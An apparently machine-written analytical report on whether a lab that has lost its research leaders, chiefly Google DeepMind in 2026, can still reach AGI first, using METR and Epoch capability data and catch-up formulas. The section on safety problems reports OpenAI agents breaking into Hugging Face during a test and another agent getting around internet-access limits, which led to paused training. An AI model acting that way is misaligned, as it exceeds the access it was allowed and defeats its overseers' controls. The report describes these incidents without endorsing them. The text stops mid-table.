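# Can exponential AI progress carry a lab to AGI first after it loses its leaders?

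## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found a company. In the following days, according to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, people in the technology industry were asking whether Google was losing the AI race. The more general question is whether AI is improving so fast that nobody's present lead means much, and a lab that has lost its research leaders can therefore still be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

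AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. Definitions differ, and the choice of definition affects which lab counts as first.

### Labs, inputs and exponential growth

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability known at the time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. In pre-training, the lab trains a very large neural network on text, code and images, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the data well. In post-training, the lab teaches this base model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems, largely by rewarding good answers. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026), by a former Google employee who now publishes forecasts, puts pre-training for the largest models at a hundred days or more, followed by months of post-training.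 Labs sometimes restart when a base model disappoints, as Google reportedly did in 2026, so a bad early choice can delay a lab by much of a year.

Building an AI model takes computing power, data, algorithms and people. Computing power means the chips, data centres and electricity. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Data is what the model learns from. Algorithms are the design of the network and the methods of training it, and a better algorithm gives the same capability with less computing power. People find the algorithms and decide which experiments get the chips, so losing a few of them could matter to a company that still has the other three inputs.

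A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two, so today's best model soon looks weak by comparison. But exponential growth alone does not change which lab is ahead. If two labs both improve at this pace and one starts four months behind, it will always have half the leader's capability and will still be four months behind after ten years.

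### Which departures count

A leadership loss is the departure, or removal from daily control, of people who set a lab's research direction or lead its main models. Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals clearly qualify. Both had co-led Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, and Vinyals left with Dean in August. Hassabis qualifies too. He stayed on as chairman of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but an Alphabet spokesperson said he would have few direct reports, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. John Jumper is a harder case. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, and Google lost a great scientist when he moved to Anthropic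 in June, but AlphaFold is not the system Google hopes will reach AGI.

The definition excludes executives who run sales, finance or products, even if the share price depends on them, unless they also choose the research, as Hassabis did. It also excludes safety staff, who work on keeping AI systems under human control, except when their research contributes to the main models, which it sometimes does.

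The definition also leaves out ordinary research engineers, which may be a mistake. FutureSearch's author, citing a statistical study of staff moves, thinks a lab's durable advantage lies in its training systems and in hundreds of mid-career people whose names never reach the press. If that is right, the departures newspapers count are a poor measure of what a lab has lost.

### The argument that the lab can still win

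The optimistic argument, in its weak form, goes like this:

1. AI capability is growing exponentially and will go on doing so until some lab reaches AGI.
2. When growth is that fast, the gaps between labs are small beside the growth still to come, so today's ranking settles little about the ranking on the day AGI arrives.
3. A lab that has lost its leaders but kept its computing power, data and money can keep pace.
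4. So such a lab can still reach AGI first.

The conclusion is modest, since something that can happen may still be unlikely, but premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. The lab four months behind stays four months behind unless something changes the relative pace, such as a lucky bet, a rival's failed training run, or a much larger supply of chips. Fast growth makes such events matter more, but the argument also needs evidence that they are likely, and that they are likely to favour the lab that has just lost its leaders.

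Premise 3 is also less certain than it seems, because a company can own computing power without giving it to its own researchers. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that Google is selling Anthropic more than 20% of the AI chips it will ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027.

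The strong form replaces premise 3 with the bolder claim that AI systems are taking over the research and engineering that produces better AI, so a lab with enough computing power can replace the people it has lost. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement once it runs with little human guidance. In *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, Romero says OpenAI and Anthropic hold this belief and expect better models with plenty of computing power to find any new algorithms AGI may need.

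That was not yet true in August 2026. If it had been, losing a chief scientist would have been only an inconvenience. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that frontier models were beginning to automate research, but that humans still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Selecting goals is a research leader's job. So far, AI has automated more of the staff's work than of the leaders', and labs are still hiring well-known people to extend that automation. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, went to OpenAI to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, and Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, intends to automate machine-learning research.

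The two forms also conflict. If models speed up the making of their successors, the lab with the best model gains the most, and the ranking becomes more fixed rather than less. Anthropic drew this conclusion in April 2023, in a passage that Romero quotes, saying that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The strong form therefore helps a lab that has lost its leaders but kept a leading model, and hurts a lab that has slipped behind.

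### The argument that it cannot

The opposing argument has the same shape:

1. Reaching AGI takes research breakthroughs, and scaling up present methods will not be enough.
2. Few people can make such breakthroughs, or recognise one early.
3. The lab has lost many of these people, and its rivals have hired them.
4. So a rival will probably reach AGI first.

Premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs, which is only that a lab with a better method would reach AGI sooner, even if scaling alone would eventually get there.

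Journalists asserted versions of premise 2 throughout the summer. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described a "tiny number of humans" who know how to direct AI research, and listed what they bring: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the power to recruit other sought-after scientists. Fortune (2026) and The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) also said that few people have the experience to build frontier models. The argument depends mainly on judgement, because engineers who stay behind gain experience with every training run, whereas nobody has a reliable way of producing judgement about ideas. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, denied that the famous have any special claim to such judgement. He wrote in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still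 winning AI talent* that the next breakthroughs are likelier to come from "ten brilliant kids fresh out of college" than from an executive who made big discoveries years ago. None of these writers tallied who has made breakthroughs, and at what age or rank.

Premise 3 is only partly true of Google. Shazeer went to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic, but Dean, Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le went to Discovery Loop, which Google has invested in and sells computing power to. Google still lost their daily work, though no frontier rival gained it. The bigger worry may be that one major departure can set off others, as Axios noted in June.

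### Gwern's two thoughts about OpenAI

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about AI scaling for years, put both arguments into one essay, *Is OpenAI OK?*, in 2024, just after OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left. The essay is about whether a lab can lose its research judgement, which Gwern calls taste, and still look healthy for years.

He begins with how OpenAI got ahead. In 2020 it had far fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or Facebook's AI laboratory, but a group of its people, among them Sutskever, Alec Radford, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, bet heavily on scaling up models just as scaling began to work. Most of them had left by 2024. By then, though, scaling was a proven recipe, and following a proven recipe takes money more than genius. So OpenAI could keep following it and growing more successful for a long time before it missed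 the next big idea.

Safety staff matter to this argument for practical as well as ethical reasons. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers and made chatbots far more useful. Gwern describes a lab that drives such people out as eating its "seed-corn".

In response to the suggestion that the remaining work might be mostly engineering, Gwern concedes that even a "braindead" OpenAI might reach AGI by inertia, with enough computing power, data and time. But he argues that nobody has shown the present way of scaling is the best one, and that a lab without taste will not choose a better way until somebody else has proved it, so it will reach AGI second. His example is the Chinese company Baidu, whose researchers published the first modern paper on scaling laws (the regular relation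 between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power) but which never came to lead the field. Baidu had researchers capable of the discovery but, on Gwern's account, nobody with the judgement to bet the company's resources on it.

The essay's weakness is that it is very hard to test. Gwern describes two possibilities, one in which OpenAI is fine and one in which it has already died and nobody has noticed. For several years, both would produce much the same news. OpenAI's releases since the essay fit the first possibility better, but Gwern had allowed for a long run of success in the second.

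### Who argued what about Google

In the summer of 2026, Google's defenders mostly pointed to its resources. Hassabis, speaking in June after Shazeer and Jumper had left, claimed "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cited talent, computing power and the reach of Google's products in his August memo, but conceded that the work had to go faster. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry's larger claims, cited Google's data, its own chips, its $132 billion in annual profit and the people who remained in *Seven reasons I wouldn’t count Google out*. He expected several companies to tie in the market for language models and thought Google might outlast the others, which is a forecast about commercial survival, not about who gets to AGI. Likewise, Albergotti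 (2026), in *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown*, thought that Google might never retake the lead and probably did not need to.

Albergotti's June column comes closest to the weak form. He wrote that one could hold that the race was nowhere near over and the lead would keep shifting, and he called this "definitely Google's view". The attribution to Google is his own. He based the argument on the possibility that text-based models might not be the route to AGI, not on the speed of growth.

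Romero, the writer who did appeal to exponential progress, used it to argue against Google. "During the exponential climb, anything can happen", he wrote on 28 July, a week before the upheaval, but he was comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. He thought labs that missed the first stage of the exponential, including Google, were out of the game. He supposed that Hassabis had withdrawn on purpose to pursue world models, which simulate the physical world, though he called this informed speculation. Turing Post's *Denouncing Bullshit* replied that Romero was holding his evidence "upside down".

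The pessimists were blunter, but they also disagreed with one another. Axios quoted Peter J. Liu, formerly of Google, who wrote that Gemini's leadership had left and more talent would follow, and Rohan Anil, once a distinguished engineer there, who wrote that "it's so over". Kan and colleagues put Google's odds of again having the best model at basically zero, but they said expressly that the trouble was neither Dean nor Shazeer. They blamed a bureaucratic and timid culture, a poor division of computing power, and the loss of many reinforcement learning researchers. They also stated the best case against their own forecast, which is that the old leadership was failing and a new team could start from a blank slate. If so, losing leaders might even help. FutureSearch thought that people were overestimating the harm from the departures and underestimating Google's lag, which it put at about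 twelve months. One can therefore be pessimistic about Google without believing that a few irreplaceable people decide the race.

### What would count as being first

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* paraphrases OpenAI's definition of AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The Indian Express defines it more loosely, as computers that in essence become as smart as humans, and Romero requires AI to be as good as humans at everything. Which lab reaches AGI first could depend on the definition. A lab with superb coding and office agents might meet OpenAI's definition years before any lab meets Romero's, and a lab that had spent those years on models of the physical world might then meet Romero's first.

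This problem arose in practice in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and three days later Huang announced that AGI had arrived. He sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and he had already made the same declaration once that year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he believed it too, but left readers to choose whether Astra, its predecessor or its successor marked the start of the new era. If the date can move by one model in either direction, it cannot establish which lab reached AGI first when the labs are only a few months apart.

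The best evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out unfamiliar game-like environments. Diario TI reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral set-up that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with a set-up adapted by OpenAI, which let the model keep its internal state between steps. With the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize declined to treat the result as proof of AGI, because the environments are bounded and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. He judged that Astra met one or two of the ten criteria he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which have no official standing.

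The answer to this report's question depends on whether Astra counts as AGI. If Huang is right that it does, OpenAI reached AGI first after losing most of the researchers Gwern credited for its rise, so a lab can win without its early leaders. The race is still open if Marcus is right. Outsiders may not see when a lab reaches AGI, because labs hold back their strongest models. Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that it had a more powerful model it had not released. How many months one lab is ahead of another on a shared measure of capability is easier to determine, and doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI.

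## How fast is AI capability growing, and how long do leads last?

Most of the measurements in this debate come from two organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR's figures are easier to interpret, since most people know what an hour of work is, but Epoch covers far more models, so it is the better source on which lab is ahead.

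### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled people, mostly software engineers and specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity, to do a set of self-contained computer tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives each task six times to an AI agent, which is a model equipped with software tools. The agent finishes most of the short tasks and fails at most of the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to the results:

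p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can work unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people.

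*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the measurement in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170, and found that the doubling time depended heavily on the starting date.

| Models released from | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
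| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Over two years, the slowest of these rates gives a 13-fold increase and the fastest nearly 300-fold. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle figure, but none for the 89 days. By November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, put the doubling time at four months. That is close to the middle row and is probably the safest single figure.

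On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, from the same month, says the correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, so the correction lengthens the 89-day doubling time only slightly. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Although the models hadn't changed, both revisions made progress look faster.

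METR's test also has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the long tasks, the data no longer show at what task length its success rate falls to one half. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of late 2025, the estimate of 320 minutes had an interval from 170 to 729. In May 2026 METR added an early version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

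METR responded with harder tests of work relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, for example, its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the optimistic argument's first premise, that capability is growing exponentially, is well supported for tasks a computer can check but much less so for choosing what to work on, which is a research leader's job.

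### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of coding, mathematics, general knowledge and other abilities. Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Because Epoch fits all the data jointly, new results can slightly shift a model's score even if nobody has retested that model.

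OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the top score has risen in a nearly straight line, at 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis dated the speedup to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

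A straight line on the ECI is consistent with exponential growth, because the shape of the trend depends on the units. The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as the model's capability rises past the benchmark's difficulty. Under that assumption, each extra point multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so the odds rise exponentially when the index rises steadily. The line doesn't prove that capability itself is growing exponentially, since a different assumption about the curve would have stretched the scale differently.

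The two measures agree fairly well, although the same models produce a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential on METR's. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch's index rose 15.6 points and METR's horizon doubled about four times, from 3.5 to 60 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose 8.2 points and the horizon doubled about 2.4 times. The index therefore rose 3.8 points per doubling in the earlier period and 3.4 in the later one.

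METR's time horizon grows exponentially if models' ability rises steadily. Its method, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes, relates success to the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task, so each equal step in ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Nothing guaranteed that ability would rise steadily, but when METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100.

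However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

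This could explain part of the very short doubling time since 2024. METR's January figures give time horizons of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (released in May 2024), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is a doubling every 80 days between the first two models and every 113 days between the last two. Three models with wide margins of error are weak evidence, but the slowdown comes where we would expect it from Fithian's result.

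### Real work, and signs of acceleration

METR's tasks are tidier than the work in most jobs. The people it times resemble new employees who know nothing of the project, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart's trend. That finding covers only a few months at one company, and Naam had little from Anthropic because it had not released comparable data. But his evidence concerns the actual work of AI labs,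 which AI would have to do to replace departed researchers.

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by over 100 experts, gives more cautious figures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Tripling in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months. They thought progress up to 2030 might plateau, continue at the present rate or accelerate dramatically.

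METR has since found signs of acceleration at Anthropic, which its staff examined from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and unreleased models' results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was.

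Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Anthropic went from three points behind the leader to slightly ahead in a little over eight months. The optimistic argument depends on this kind of change in relative pace, though Anthropic had started only about eleven weeks behind.

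### Who has held the top place

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", which overstates the turnover between labs because Epoch also counts records a lab sets by beating its own model.

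In Epoch's later table, which uses data from 1 September 2026, the developer changed nine times. In the other eight cases, one OpenAI model replaced another.

| Developer in first place | Model that took the lead | Date | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
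| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | still first on 1 September |

A developer's median stay in the lead is 78 days, or about eleven weeks, excluding GPT-4's long run and Anthropic's unfinished one. Even this figure makes the contest look closer than it was. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led for 668 of 831 days, or 80% of the time, compared with 15% for Anthropic and 5% for Google. OpenAI lost the lead five times, including at the start and end of that period, and regained it within twelve weeks the first four times.

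Only three labs have held first place since GPT-4, and they have passed one another fairly often. Elon Musk's xAI came closest to joining them in July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored 146.9 against a record of 147.5, but it did not keep up. A lab that loses its leaders but stays among the three is in a very different position from one that has dropped out.

Some of the nine changes of developer are within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, but in the scores behind Epoch's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 ahead, which would leave only eight changes.

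### What a gap is worth in time

A two-point lead amounts to about seven and a half weeks of progress at 14 points a year, or seven weeks at 15 points a year. Two points is also roughly the average gain from a new record, since the 17 records together raised the top score by 36 points.

Time is a better unit for a lead than points or hours of human work. A follower that reaches today's top score four months from now is four months behind, whether the scale is Epoch's or METR's and whether the curve is straight or exponential. But the measurements are imprecise relative to the size of the leads. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three months' progress in each direction. The error in a comparison between two models may be smaller, because the same doubtful benchmarks can push both scores the same way. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*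 (Barry, 2026) introduced a new statistical method for the index partly so that Epoch could compare models directly, but a lead of a few weeks still deserves little confidence.

By this conversion, OpenAI was three weeks behind Anthropic in Epoch's September data. Google's best public model was 5.4 points behind, or about four and a half months. xAI was nearly five and a half months behind, Meta a little over six, and Thinking Machines Lab about ten and a half. The estimate for Google is less than half FutureSearch's twelve months. Both figures warrant caution, partly because Google's highest score came from a Flash model, part of its smaller and cheaper line.

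Followers outside these companies aren't far behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it or train it further. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 study. They also found an average gap of 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the usual rate, so the lag is between four and seven months, depending on the measure. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four in the data Epoch used. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, slightly more than Google's best public model a month later.

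These lags limit how far a lab can fall behind. No matter who has left, a lab that still has money and chips can start again from an open model a few months behind the frontier. But its rivals can do the same, and overtaking the current best model is harder than matching one from a few months earlier.

### Why public rankings misstate the real lead

All of these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test, but labs use their best models internally before releasing them. When METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed.

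Labs also give some customers a model months before others. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own and that selected partners were already using it ahead of a public release. Epoch lists an early version of Mythos without a score, so OpenAI is first in its table from April until 9 June. Anthropic may already have been ahead for part of that time.

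Another distortion comes from how much computing power a lab lets a model use on each answer. Five of OpenAI's twelve records since February 2024 belong to "Pro" versions, which use more. Claude Fable 5 led the ordinary GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points, or more than three months, but led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results, although Epoch reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. METR's coverage has more gaps. In spring 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it advises readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

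Since August 2026, safety problems have made rankings even harder to read. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training and tool use more widely for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* then relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which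 had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

A pause in training sets a lab back, though two weeks at the average rate is only about half a point on the index. A lab that cancels a release loses a place in the public rankings, but its researchers may still have the model or what they learned from building it. If a lab drops in the rankings soon after its chief scientist leaves, outsiders can't tell from the rankings alone whether it has lost research ability or is holding back a model it considers unsafe.

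## When can a lab that is behind overtake the leader?

By Epoch's September 2026 scores, Google was about four and a half months behind Anthropic, and Meta a little over six. Either could still reach AGI first, but only if its pace relative to Anthropic's rises enough, and soon enough. Some simple formulas give the required increase.

### Growing at the same rate

Suppose the leader's capability is 2 on some scale, the follower's is 1, and both double every four months. A year later the leader is at 16 and the follower at 8. The absolute gap has grown from 1 to 8, but the ratio is still two to one and the follower is still four months behind. In general, if both labs double every T months and the follower is L months behind, its capability is 2^(−L/T) times the leader's. This ratio does not depend on the date, so both it and the lag stay constant.

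Two people can therefore look at the same chart and disagree, one concluding that the leader is pulling away and the other that the gap is trivial. The lag determines which lab reaches AGI first, though the widening gap may matter to customers, or to a government worried about what the leader could do with its models. To get ahead, the follower needs to grow faster or make a sudden jump. It can also narrow the gap through spillover, by picking up the leader's ideas.

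### A faster follower

Let the leader double every T_L months and the follower every T_F months, and let the follower start m doublings behind. After t months the leader has gained t/T_L doublings and the follower t/T_F. They are level once the follower has gained m more doublings than the leader, which happens at

t = m × T_L × T_F / (T_L − T_F)

If a follower starts one doubling behind and doubles every three months while the leader doubles every four, it catches up after 12 months. By then it has doubled four times and the leader three. If it doubles every three and a half months instead, catching up takes 28 months.

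It may not have 28 months, because the race ends when somebody reaches AGI. If the leader is n doublings short of AGI, it arrives after n × T_L months. The follower arrives after (n + m) × T_F months, so it is first only if

T_F / T_L < n / (n + m)

If the follower starts one doubling behind (m = 1) and the leader is ten doublings from AGI, the follower's doubling time must be below 91% of the leader's for it to reach AGI first. If the leader is only two doublings away, it must be below 67%. A follower that doubles every three months, against a leader that doubles every four, would therefore reach AGI seven months before the leader in the first case (33 months against 40) and one month after it in the second (nine against eight).

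### The nearer AGI is, the more a lead counts

The same condition is easier to use when stated in months. If the leader is D months from AGI and the follower is L months behind, the follower must average more than 1 + L/D times the leader's rate of progress to reach AGI first. The table uses the lags in Epoch's September scores to show what percentage faster than Anthropic each lab would have to progress.

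| Lab and lag behind Anthropic | Anthropic one year from AGI | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3 weeks | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Google, 4.5 months | 38% | 19% | 8% |
| xAI, 5.5 months | 46% | 23% | 9% |
| Meta, 6 months | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 10.5 months | 88% | 44% | 18% |

A lab's defenders can't easily argue both that AGI is a year or two away and that today's ranking doesn't matter. This is a problem for the optimistic argument, because fast exponential growth is also one of the main reasons to think AGI is close. Speeding up the whole industry wouldn't help either. If every lab's pace doubled tomorrow, Google's lag would shrink to two and a quarter months, but the time left before AGI would also halve, so Google would need the same advantage as before.

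The conflict is milder if AGI is defined more strictly. Suppose Anthropic were a year from meeting OpenAI's economic definition and five years from meeting Romero's stricter one. Google would need to progress 38% faster than Anthropic to win by the first definition, but only 8% faster to win by the second.

An advantage of 38% for a year is large but not unheard of. For about eight months up to June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose more than 50% faster than the frontier's usual rate, but Anthropic had not first lost its research leaders.

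### What a slowdown costs

Suppose a lab's AI capability doubles every four months until the lab loses its leaders, and every five months afterward. A year after the loss, its capability has doubled 2.4 times instead of three. At its old pace, the lab would have reached that level in 9.6 months, so the loss has delayed it by 2.4 months. The delay grows by a fifth of a month every month, reaching 4.8 months after two years.

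A brief interruption sets a lab back much less than a lasting slowdown. If the lab makes no progress for two months while a new team settles in, then goes back to doubling every four months, it stays two months behind its old path. The effect of losing leaders therefore depends mainly on whether the lab's pace recovers. That will be hard to judge from the first few months of news, because a slowdown from doubling every four months to every five puts the lab only about two and a half weeks behind after three months.

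A lab that was ahead when it lost its research leaders is in a better position. If it leads by one doubling and its doubling time slows to five months, a rival that still doubles every four months catches up after 20 months. The lab will have doubled four more times by then, so if it was less than four doublings from AGI, it gets there first. An early AGI date therefore helps a lab that was ahead when its research leaders left and hurts one that was behind.

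### Self-reinforcing growth

In these examples, a lab's growth rate does not depend on how capable its models already are. If models help to build their successors, it does. The usual equation is

dA/dt = k × A^(1+b)

Here A is capability and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k represents the lab's other inputs, such as chips and people, and b is the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential when b = 0. When b is above zero, the growth rate rises with capability, and at b = 1 each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

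To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^(1+b) and integrate from the starting capability A₀. This gives

1/A^b = 1/A₀^b − b × k × t

The right-hand side falls to zero at a finite time, and at that moment A is infinite:

t* = 1 / (b × k × A₀^b)

The follower's t* comes before the leader's only if

k_follower / k_leader > (A_leader / A_follower)^b

Suppose b = 1, the leader is at 2, the follower is at 1, and k is 1/24 per month for both. The leader's next doubling takes six months, the one after takes three, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so its level grows without limit as the total approaches twelve months. The follower needs those twelve months just to reach the leader's present level. To overtake the leader within that time, it would need a k more than twice the leader's.

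No real quantity becomes infinite, so it is safer to set a finite goal, A_goal. A lab then needs (1/A₀^b − 1/A_goal^b) / (b × k) months to reach it. For a follower one doubling behind, this gives the minimum ratio of its k to the leader's:

| Strength of feedback | Goal 2 doublings from the leader | Goal 10 doublings away | Goal at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 (exponential) | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
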